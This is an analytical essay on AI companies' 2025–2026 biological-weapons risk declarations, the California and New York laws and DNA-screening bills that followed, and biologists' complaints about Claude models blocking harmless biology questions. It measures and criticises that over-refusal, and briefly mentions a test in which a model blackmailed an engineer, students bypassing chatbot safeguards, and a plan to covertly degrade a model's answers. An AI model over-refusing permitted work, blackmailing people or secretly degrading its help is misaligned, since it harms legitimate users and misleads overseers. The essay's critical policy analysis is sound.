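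The declaration is better evidence that the company took the risk seriously. Managers who don't care about biological misuse get nothing from the safeguards except publicity, so the same expense is harder for them to justify. A company could also have issued a warning without adding safeguards, which would have been much cheaper. But the strength of this signal depends on how much the safeguards cost, and Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". In August 2026 Kahn reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, so the safeguards evidently did not cripple the business. The growth does not show that warnings sell models either, since strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools drove part of it.

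Withholding Mythos comes closer to passing the test. A company that exaggerates a model's danger and then keeps it off the market gives up revenue it could have earned safely. A company whose model really is dangerous loses less by withholding it, because it avoids the consequences of an attack. This assumes that the company could otherwise have served all the customers it turned away.

Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the next thresholds for weapons or for automated AI research could have forced it to stop developing new models, perhaps for years. A declaration with that consequence would have convinced a lot of people, but the prospect of having to stop also gave Anthropic a reason never to make one. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked those capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. In *Anthropic's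 RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund thought that an actual pause would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic considered the risks serious.

### Google's quieter disclosure

On 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, Google made a similar declaration with much less emphasis. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Google's Gemini model that spends longer reasoning. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google also uses an alert threshold to detect when a model is approaching this level.

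Google judged that Deep Think's knowledge of some stages of making such weapons was enough to reach the alert threshold, but it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the level itself. It took "a precautionary approach", with measures to prevent dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, penalties for abusive accounts and tests of its defences against jailbreaks. It added that carrying out such an attack in the real world is difficult and prone to failure. Its protection against theft already met its own policy's standard for the level, so Google had less extra security work to do than Anthropic.

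Google's statement was very close in substance to what Anthropic and OpenAI declared, but Google put it on the eighth page of the model card, after the model's scores in mathematics and coding.

Google's disclosure was quiet, but The Decoder still covered it. *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, and that in practice this meant it could significantly help people with few resources. Google was sure the model had reached the alert threshold but didn't know whether the help was significant, so the article sounded more alarming than the original disclosure.

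The comparison suggests that companies have reasons to add biological safeguards even when they aren't seeking publicity. It also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI could have taken the same precautions with less of it. Their interviews with TIME and Axios were a separate choice, and competitive signalling is a more plausible explanation for the interviews than for the safeguards.

Publicity can serve a race to the top as well as a sales campaign, however, because it puts pressure on rivals to follow. Google accepts part of this reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which says that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Google's quietness doesn't prove that its motives are purer, since a company with many consumer products may not want people to associate them with weapons.

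### Were the commitments too weak?

Other critics thought Anthropic was promising too little or not keeping its promises. On the day Opus 4 came out, Garrison Lovely argued in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the company had dropped one of its earliest commitments. In September 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", but it was now releasing a model under ASL-3 and Lovely could find no definition of ASL-4 in its policy.

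An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the company had also promised detailed tests to warn that a model was getting close to ASL-4, and these were missing. He acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but the main list of revisions did not mention it.

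Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped the promise. The change log in Anthropic's 2026 policy records the decision under 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the launch. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining the tests for each level in advance would add needless complexity. That reason is sensible, but the timing was convenient, because the promise was about to fall due.

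One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, because it was only treating Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3. If so, the precautionary wording protected the company from accusations of breaking its promise as well as of exaggerating the danger. Another reader agreed with Lovely's criticism but thought companies that neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions were far worse.

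Lovely considered a different change more serious. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had removed more of its own staff from the list of people whom ASL-3 security must be able to stop. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. This reasoning fits a threshold about novices fairly well. The timing still looks bad, and Karnofsky's later account does little to change that. He wrote that staff had disagreed about what the security standard meant. He thought that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available, but that Anthropic probably met the easier version of the standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

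### The promise to hold models back

The largest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding requirements are now recommendations for the industry.

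Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited the uncertain evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement by attaching such serious consequences to some conclusions.

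Anthropic promised to keep its biological safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known weapons, whatever its competitors did. It also promised to delay extremely capable future models if it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but only while it had a clear lead.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and a footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

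Karnofsky expected some regulators to conclude that the companies' views on what safety requires were "just cheap talk", because the companies did not plan to act on them unilaterally. He accepted that this was mostly true, and that it had been true before the rewrite. Others might conclude that voluntary policies were not enough and that governments had to step in. He thought this was mostly true as well.

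Sacks could take that second conclusion as support for his accusation, since Anthropic was now saying openly that the strictest safeguards would be workable only if rules bound its competitors. Williams and Freund instead wrote that if Anthropic really believed this, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it was.

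## What did policymakers make of the declarations?

American legislators used the AI companies' warnings about biology to argue for new laws, but they rarely cited the declarations. They relied more on an old classroom exercise, a remark by OpenAI's chief executive at a banking conference, and an open letter. In 2025 state legislators wanted AI companies to publish their thresholds and test results, but by mid-2026 the proposal with the broadest support would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders and would place no requirements on AI companies.

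### California's expert report

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He then asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and one day before OpenAI published its forecast.

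They wrote that the evidence of AI helping novices towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown since their March draft, and they took most of that evidence from the companies' own documents. They reported that Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 because "it could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Taken literally, this means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary, which would be a strange reason for adding them. The second "not" is a mistake. The writers clearly meant that Anthropic could not rule out a need for the safeguards, so they did include the company's caveat, but worded it wrongly.

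Bommasani and colleagues cited o3's score against expert virologists and OpenAI's view that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. They then wrote that Claude 4 Opus "has demonstrated similar CBRN-related capabilities". Their examples were helping users to get biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and to "source nuclear-grade uranium". The uranium example is irrelevant, since the classifiers that Anthropic switched on in May covered only biological weapons. "Demonstrated" is also too strong for a model that Anthropic had not placed above its threshold.

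The writers were more careful about the risk in general. They listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the dangers with "unclear but growing evidence", and noted that some experts thought such dangers were decades away while others expected them within months. They advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is nearly the same idea as novice uplift. By that standard, Anthropic's planning trial was more relevant than any score comparing a model with virologists, but the passages on Opus 4 don't mention the trial's result.

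Bommasani and colleagues wanted the state to get better evidence by making companies publish more about their testing, encouraging outside assessments, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm. They did not endorse a particular bill. They acknowledged that many companies had published thresholds and promised to act on them, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether real accountability would follow.

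### SB 53 and the duty to report a threshold

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, turned many of these recommendations into SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), shows what evidence legislators had.

The committee's main evidence on biological weapons was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students tested whether several chatbots would help a person without specialist training make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, they had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens, with advice on obtaining and spreading them. The exercise took place in 2023 and used much weaker models than Opus 4. The committee's account also doesn't compare the chatbots with a search engine, although the committee adopted marginal risk as its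 standard a few pages later.

The committee cited the Claude 4 system card for the test in which the model blackmailed an engineer, but not for the biology results or ASL-3. Journalists had also given more attention to the blackmail test in May.

In some places the committee reached more alarming conclusions than Anthropic or OpenAI. It wrote that a frontier model can guide a user in making "a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities". The companies' 2025 declarations, which the committee did not cite, concerned help with known threats.

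The companies' warnings did influence one part of the bill. The committee quoted two passages from the California report to argue that developers should disclose their thresholds. In one, Google warned that a model was approaching its threshold for cyberattacks. The other was OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement from April. The committee did not use the sentence about Opus 4's safeguards, which comes immediately before the Google passage in the report.

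Thresholds were useful, the committee argued, because they show what a developer worries about and give outside experts something to test a model against. Wiener agreed to amendments that would require large developers to:

- publish their thresholds, how they test for them and what they will do when a model reaches one
- state at each release whether the model had reached a threshold, and explain their reasoning
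- tell the state's Attorney General within 15 days when a model reached a threshold for the first time

The last of these would have turned some declarations into legal filings. The bill's list of "critical safety incidents" included the first time a model crossed a threshold, along with stolen models and deaths. But the wording covered a model "attaining" a threshold, and Anthropic had said it did not know whether Opus 4 had done so. A company in that position could have argued that it had nothing to report, though it would have had to file if it were sure that its model was dangerous. That would have given companies a reason to remain uncertain. The duty to explain their reasoning at release would have limited the problem, because it applied whether or not they were sure.

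Business groups criticized the bill on two grounds. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that companies might be investigated over "assumptions about what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Its main example was a model escaping human control, but the objection applies equally to a precautionary designation, which is also based on what a model might enable. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued instead that the bill missed dangerous models from small companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Steven Adler had made a similar point about DeepSeek to argue for more urgency.

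### What the law kept

By the time the committee prepared its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, OpenAI had released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 under its High safeguards. The committee did not mention either designation or ASL-3. It also dropped OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement but kept the MIT exercise.

Wiener had narrowed the bill considerably to meet objections, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

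| Proposal in July | In the September text |
|---|---|
| Publish thresholds and planned responses | Kept, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Publish risk assessments at each release | Kept, as summaries |
| Report the first crossing of a threshold | Dropped |
| Independent audits from 2030 | Dropped |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Cut to $1 million |

Most of the remaining "critical safety incidents" involve actual death, injury or damage. A company that decides its model has reached a biological threshold therefore has no incident to report, and the public still learns of the decision from a system card.

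The law made the voluntary policies partly binding. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the committee noted that failing to do so can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law's rules on changes would not have prevented Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026.

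SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Legislators were mainly concerned about concealment, and the committee compared AI companies to tobacco firms that hid what they knew about cancer. But the wording also appears to cover exaggeration, so a company that invented a biological danger to advertise its model could be breaking the law. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a company that honestly said it could not rule out a biological danger.

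The definition of catastrophic risk still accounts for marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, the broad class of AI that includes chatbots. As with the companies' own baselines, a developer therefore cannot discount information because a rival's chatbot also provides it.

In the letter of support that the committee printed, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, and argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety. Anthropic did not mention that it had activated ASL-3 less than four months earlier. The omission is some evidence against the accusation of regulatory capture that David Sacks made the following month, because a letter to legislators was an obvious place to use the declaration if Anthropic had meant it to frighten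 them into passing rules.

### "Sam Altman is right"

New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and its sponsors were waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. The bill required the largest AI companies to have safety protocols for severe risks, including AI helping people make biological weapons. It was tougher than California's in some respects. Companies would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, and could face fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations.

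On 31 July 2025 the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, wrote in a press release, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, that "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now" (Gounardes, 2025). They reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AI's ability to create biothreats "quite significant" and had complained that the world was not taking the company seriously despite its attempts to "flash the warning lights".

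Altman had said this on 22 July at a conference on capital rules for large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). When an audience member asked what kept him up at night, Altman described three fears. The first was that "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and uses it before anyone else can mount a defence. He imagined an enemy of the United States designing a biological weapon, which he said would be hard to picture without an AI far more intelligent than people. He added that the biological and cybersecurity capabilities of current models were "getting quite significant".

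The two legislators quoted Altman's words accurately but changed the emphasis by leaving out cybersecurity and the superintelligent enemy. They also used his warning to argue for regulation, which he had not done in that answer. He had said he didn't know what else OpenAI could do. Later in the same conversation, when discussing how quickly rich countries would adopt AI, he named "risk tolerance and regulation" as probably the biggest challenge, although he thought there were good reasons for both.

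Gounardes and Bores had more precise evidence available than Altman's remark. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent as a High capability model two weeks before their statement, and Semafor had reported the designation on the morning of Altman's talk. A formal designation under a published policy is a better argument for making such policies compulsory than an unscripted remark. But the remark was easier to use in a press release because it came from a famous person and had no caveat, whereas OpenAI had admitted when it made the designation that it lacked definitive evidence.

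The legislators also quoted the California report's warning that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". Both states relied on the same small set of company statements and expert reports, so their similar conclusions are weaker confirmation than if they had used independent sources.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

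### Washington turns to DNA orders

Before Anthropic made its declaration, federal officials were already working on a different remedy, which was to have suppliers screen orders for custom DNA. Laboratories can order this DNA online, and someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may need to do the same. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is legitimate. Several suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily.

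President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a federal framework for DNA screening in 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In May, shortly before Opus 4 came out, he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, recommended requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also called for government testing of leading models for national security risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction.

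In early 2026 two senators proposed making screening compulsory for the whole market. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 January. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules.

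Supporters of the bill described its purpose differently, and a senator could vote for it without accepting the argument that it was needed because of AI. In the press release *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), the sponsors stressed American leadership and keeping biotechnology away from "bad actors". Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, traced the bill partly to a national commission on biotechnology and saw it as a first fix for a system with no clear oversight of biological risks. Rocco, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that the bill responded to concern about AI lowering the barrier for malicious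 people.

The heads of the AI companies joined in on 3 June 2026, when Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a public letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Nobel laureates and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The foundation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting grand claims about AI, also signed. One signatory, quoted in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), called the group "unusual bedfellows".

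The full text, which a biotechnology magazine printed as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), mentions neither ASL-3 nor OpenAI's High designation, but it is more careful than most of what legislators wrote. The signatories noted that AI systems now beat virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures, but called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". That was a fair description, since a laboratory trial four months earlier had not found that AI helped novices much. They saw "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that had held back attackers "will meaningfully erode".

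*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, quoted the sentence about a real possibility but omitted the qualifying sentence about mixed evidence. In the headline, the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy" to create biological weapons, which presented a possible future as a present fact.

In a letter to the White House science office three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, also quoted the "real possibility" and left out the mixed evidence (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He cited studies of specialised AI tools that design toxic molecules or proteins, which are different from the chatbots in the companies' declarations. His main complaint, which did not depend on this evidence, was that more than 400 days after Trump's order he could not tell whether the 90-day revision existed. He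 also asked whether the government should regulate AI in biology and whether that would require a new agency.

| Official text | Does it cite a 2025 declaration? | What happened to the caveat? | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Yes, on Opus 4 | Garbled, then missing | More public evidence from developers |
| Assembly committee, July 2025 | No, but it quotes OpenAI's April statement | "On the cusp" kept | Disclosure of thresholds and first crossings |
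| Assembly committee, September 2025 | No | Nothing to keep | Published thresholds and risk summaries |
| Gounardes and Bores, July 2025 | No, it quotes Altman's talk | Nothing to keep | The RAISE Act |
| Office of Senator Ossoff, June 2026 | No, it quotes the executives' letter | "Genuinely mixed" left out | The overdue DNA-screening framework |

By November 2026 the executive branch had produced a new screening policy, but it applied only to federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative considered the system workable and urged Congress to extend it to those without federal funding.

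### Why screening suited both sides

A law based on "we cannot rule it out" is difficult to write. It must define which models it covers, which tests count and what result should trigger a duty, and the companies themselves were unsure how to interpret their tests. California spent two legislative sessions on these questions and ended up asking developers to publish their own answers. A screening law avoids these questions because it works the same way whether AI makes novices five times as dangerous or no more dangerous at all. The executives presented this as an advantage in their letter: "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI."

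The proposal was also easier politically. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributed its momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents and an industry that wanted binding rules.

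AI companies had an obvious reason to sign. DNA suppliers would do the checking and keep the records, while AI developers would face no new tests, licences or limits on release. Their chief executives could speak frankly about biological weapons without inviting rules on their own products. Because signing required little of them, it is weaker evidence of how seriously they take the danger than the expensive safeguards are.

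They also had a good reason to sign apart from any wish to avoid regulation. Someone who avoids a company's classifiers by downloading another model may still need to buy DNA, and a supplier that screens orders could catch that person whichever model gave the advice. Screening therefore partly addresses Adler's fear about careless developers, which a rule covering only Anthropic or OpenAI could not do.

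The DNA companies had their own interest in a screening law. Many of the largest already screen, so a law would cost them little and force less careful competitors to bear the same expense. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy. Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic, but hardly anyone seems to have minded in the case of the DNA companies, probably because so few people oppose the rule itself.

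Screening has gaps. It does nothing about chemical weapons, which OpenAI's High level also covers, or about germs that an attacker gets without ordering DNA. AI may also help people evade it, a danger Anthropic had tested for in 2025. The letter's signatories wanted suppliers to keep records so that, if a threat got past the first check, investigators could trace an attack to orders that had looked harmless one at a time. An American law also cannot bind a foreign supplier with no American customers, although Hopkins thinks access to the American market could persuade many suppliers abroad to screen.

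A screening law would also not give anyone outside an AI company the power to check the company's judgement about a model. Such federal checks were still voluntary in September 2026, when the Trump administration was reviewing OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI had designated Astra Critical, its highest level, for cyberattacks rather than biology. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), and said working closely with governments would matter more as AI advanced.

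## How did biologists and the wider public respond?

The declarations mattered to biologists mostly because Claude began refusing some of their questions. Complaints grew much louder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. The company has since relaxed its filters, but more for students and patients than for professional researchers. The wider public's view is harder to establish because no pollster appears to have asked about the declarations.

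### Why most blocked questions are innocent

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question, so a classifier will sometimes block a harmless question, which engineers call a false positive. Because dangerous questions are rare, false positives can far outnumber correct blocks even if the classifier seldom makes a mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a chatbot a million questions about biology, 100 of which are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

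| Type of question | Asked | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the blocked questions are dangerous. In general, if *p* is the share of all questions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous questions the classifier blocks and *f* the share of harmless questions it blocks, then the dangerous share of blocked questions is

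*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is one in 10,000, so *f* would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 for even half of the blocked questions to be dangerous.

A list of absurd refusals therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is bad. In this example, 99 per cent of harmless questions still get an answer. But people who study viruses get more of the mistaken refusals, because they routinely ask questions close to those the classifier is meant to block.

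### From Opus 4 to Fable 5

In September 2025, Anthropic described the ASL-3 measures on Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons-related tasks. They still interfered with ordinary work, and Holden Karnofsky later listed wrongly blocked customer questions among the burdens of ASL-3. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick recalled that Opus's safeguards could be "comically strict" before Fable came out. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

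The best measurements come from Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a test developed mainly at SecureBio. They asked 52 models from ten developers 542 questions written by specialists. They think a model should refuse to answer 398 of the questions for ordinary users and should answer the other 144, some of which were written to come close to dangerous subjects.

Opus 4 refused just over 90 per cent of the dangerous questions, while Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without ASL-3, refused 28 per cent. The gap roughly indicates how much difference the safeguards made, although the tests took place in 2026, after Anthropic had had months to adjust the safeguards.

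Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. Anthropic's most heavily protected models did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 79 per cent, and their mistakes were mostly on subjects near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5, also released under a declaration, refused hardly any harmless questions, but it refused only 73 per cent of the dangerous ones. Stricter models weren't always more accurate. The four Claude models that refused the largest share of dangerous questions still answered many on one dangerous topic, which the researchers kept secret.

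Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the launch but got a normal answer a day later. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines also went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier had blocked a session in which the only input was "Hello".

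Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, measured the problem more systematically. In the four days after launch, they entered 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines. Fable 5 passed 243 of them (48.6 per cent) to the weaker model. The rate was 89 per cent for questions about cancer, and questions containing the word "survive" almost always triggered the filter, but no question about treatment did. They concluded that the filter responded to vocabulary and phrasing rather than to signs of bad intent. They took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which may have favoured some phrasings over others.

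Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no diversion. Both figures can be right, because most people used the model for other tasks, such as writing software. The average for all users is therefore a poor guide to what a doctor or biologist experienced.

These cases differ from the illustrative example above, in which the classifier makes occasional mistakes, because Anthropic had intentionally set Fable 5's filter to catch nearly everything about biology. Each block was also less disruptive than an outright refusal, since the person still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which was probably just as good for a question about protein.

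### Hacking and biology

Understanding AI attributed the strict safeguards to Fable 5's hacking ability, which matches that of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld in April. That ability largely explains why Anthropic wanted such heavy safeguards before releasing the model to everyone, but it does not fully explain why the company also blocked biology.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for that at launch. It was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use that virus in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design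 a dangerous one.

The 2025 declarations were about novices, but Anthropic blocked biology in Fable 5 more because of capable attackers. The June complaints are therefore only partly a reaction to the 2025 declarations.

The most quoted complaints that week were about AI research, not biology. Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on advanced AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed this within a day or so and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". That apology did not cover the biology filter, which had been visible to users from the start. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the model wouldn't help people "working on AI for cancer", but he too was objecting to the limits on AI research. The criticism that best fits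 the biology filter came from Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Cremieux's essay

The fullest attack on Anthropic's approach to biology, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, appeared later that month, while an American export-control order kept Fable 5 offline. An anonymous biologist wrote it as a guest post for the Cremieux newsletter. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist twice quotes Mechanize's essays to support the argument.

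The biologist argues that every technology can do both good and harm, so a company that wants special restrictions should have to show that its technology is unusually dangerous. Anthropic's policy reverses that burden of proof, which explains much of the disagreement. The laboratory trial of February 2026 supports the biologist's scepticism about novices using 2025 models, but it didn't test experts or any model as capable as Fable 5.

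The biologist also thinks Anthropic overestimates what intelligence can do. Drug discovery is slow because researchers have to test ideas on living systems, and better reasoning can't replace most of that work. If progress is gradual, governments will have time to respond to dangers as they appear. The same obstacle should also slow an attacker. But the biologist thinks AI could save millions of lives through biology, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it adds little danger. The essay concedes that a model able to invent a revolutionary treatment might also be able to devise new poisons.

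Another complaint is that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's weapons tests. The biologist so examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test the company had released to approved applicants, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. In another, a sample that was supposed to contain a particular bacterium matched a fungus. The biologist spent only about an hour finding the first problems, used an AI tool for some of the checking and admitted that some criticisms might be wrong. Errors in the released test are a reason to want an independent check of the secret ones, though they don't show that the secret ones are bad.

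The essay's argument about harm is its weakest. The biologist predicts that rules modelled on Fable 5's filters would block health questions and undergraduate coursework. Adiniaev and colleagues' results make the prediction about health questions believable, but the biologist doesn't describe any research project that the filters delayed or prevented.

### Anthropic's reply and the researchers still waiting

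Anthropic answered its critics on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which did not mention the essay. The company admitted that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". It wrote that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. It also explained why dangerous biology queries are difficult to separate from legitimate ones. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

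Staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions. The change mostly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The classifier still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

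Constantinides and Quick ran into the remaining restrictions in September. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in patient samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. The two biologists wrote "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" after Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds.

The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave it 75 per cent. The best answers from two Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85 per cent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's. The test was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and marked the answers. But the two biologists' practical conclusion, that researchers whose work Claude might block need a second model, doesn't depend on the exact marks.

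An attacker blocked by Claude's filters can also switch models. When Marshall and colleagues tested the older DeepSeek-V3.1, it answered about 95 per cent of the questions they thought a model should refuse. The filters therefore deny an attacker only what Claude can do better than the best unprotected model. That seems to be very little for a summary of published research on saponin, but it may be much more for the difficult design work that worried Anthropic about Fable 5.

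Later measurements suggest that some of the blocking was unnecessary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7 per cent a week later. It still refused about 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had evidently loosened the filter with almost no loss of safety on this test, which doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. Even after the change, Opus 5.5 refused far more harmless questions than any model in the original study.

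### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic accommodates professionals mainly by verifying who they are and then relaxing the filters. ASL-3 had allowed exemptions for vetted organisations since 2025. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with filters designed for professional research.

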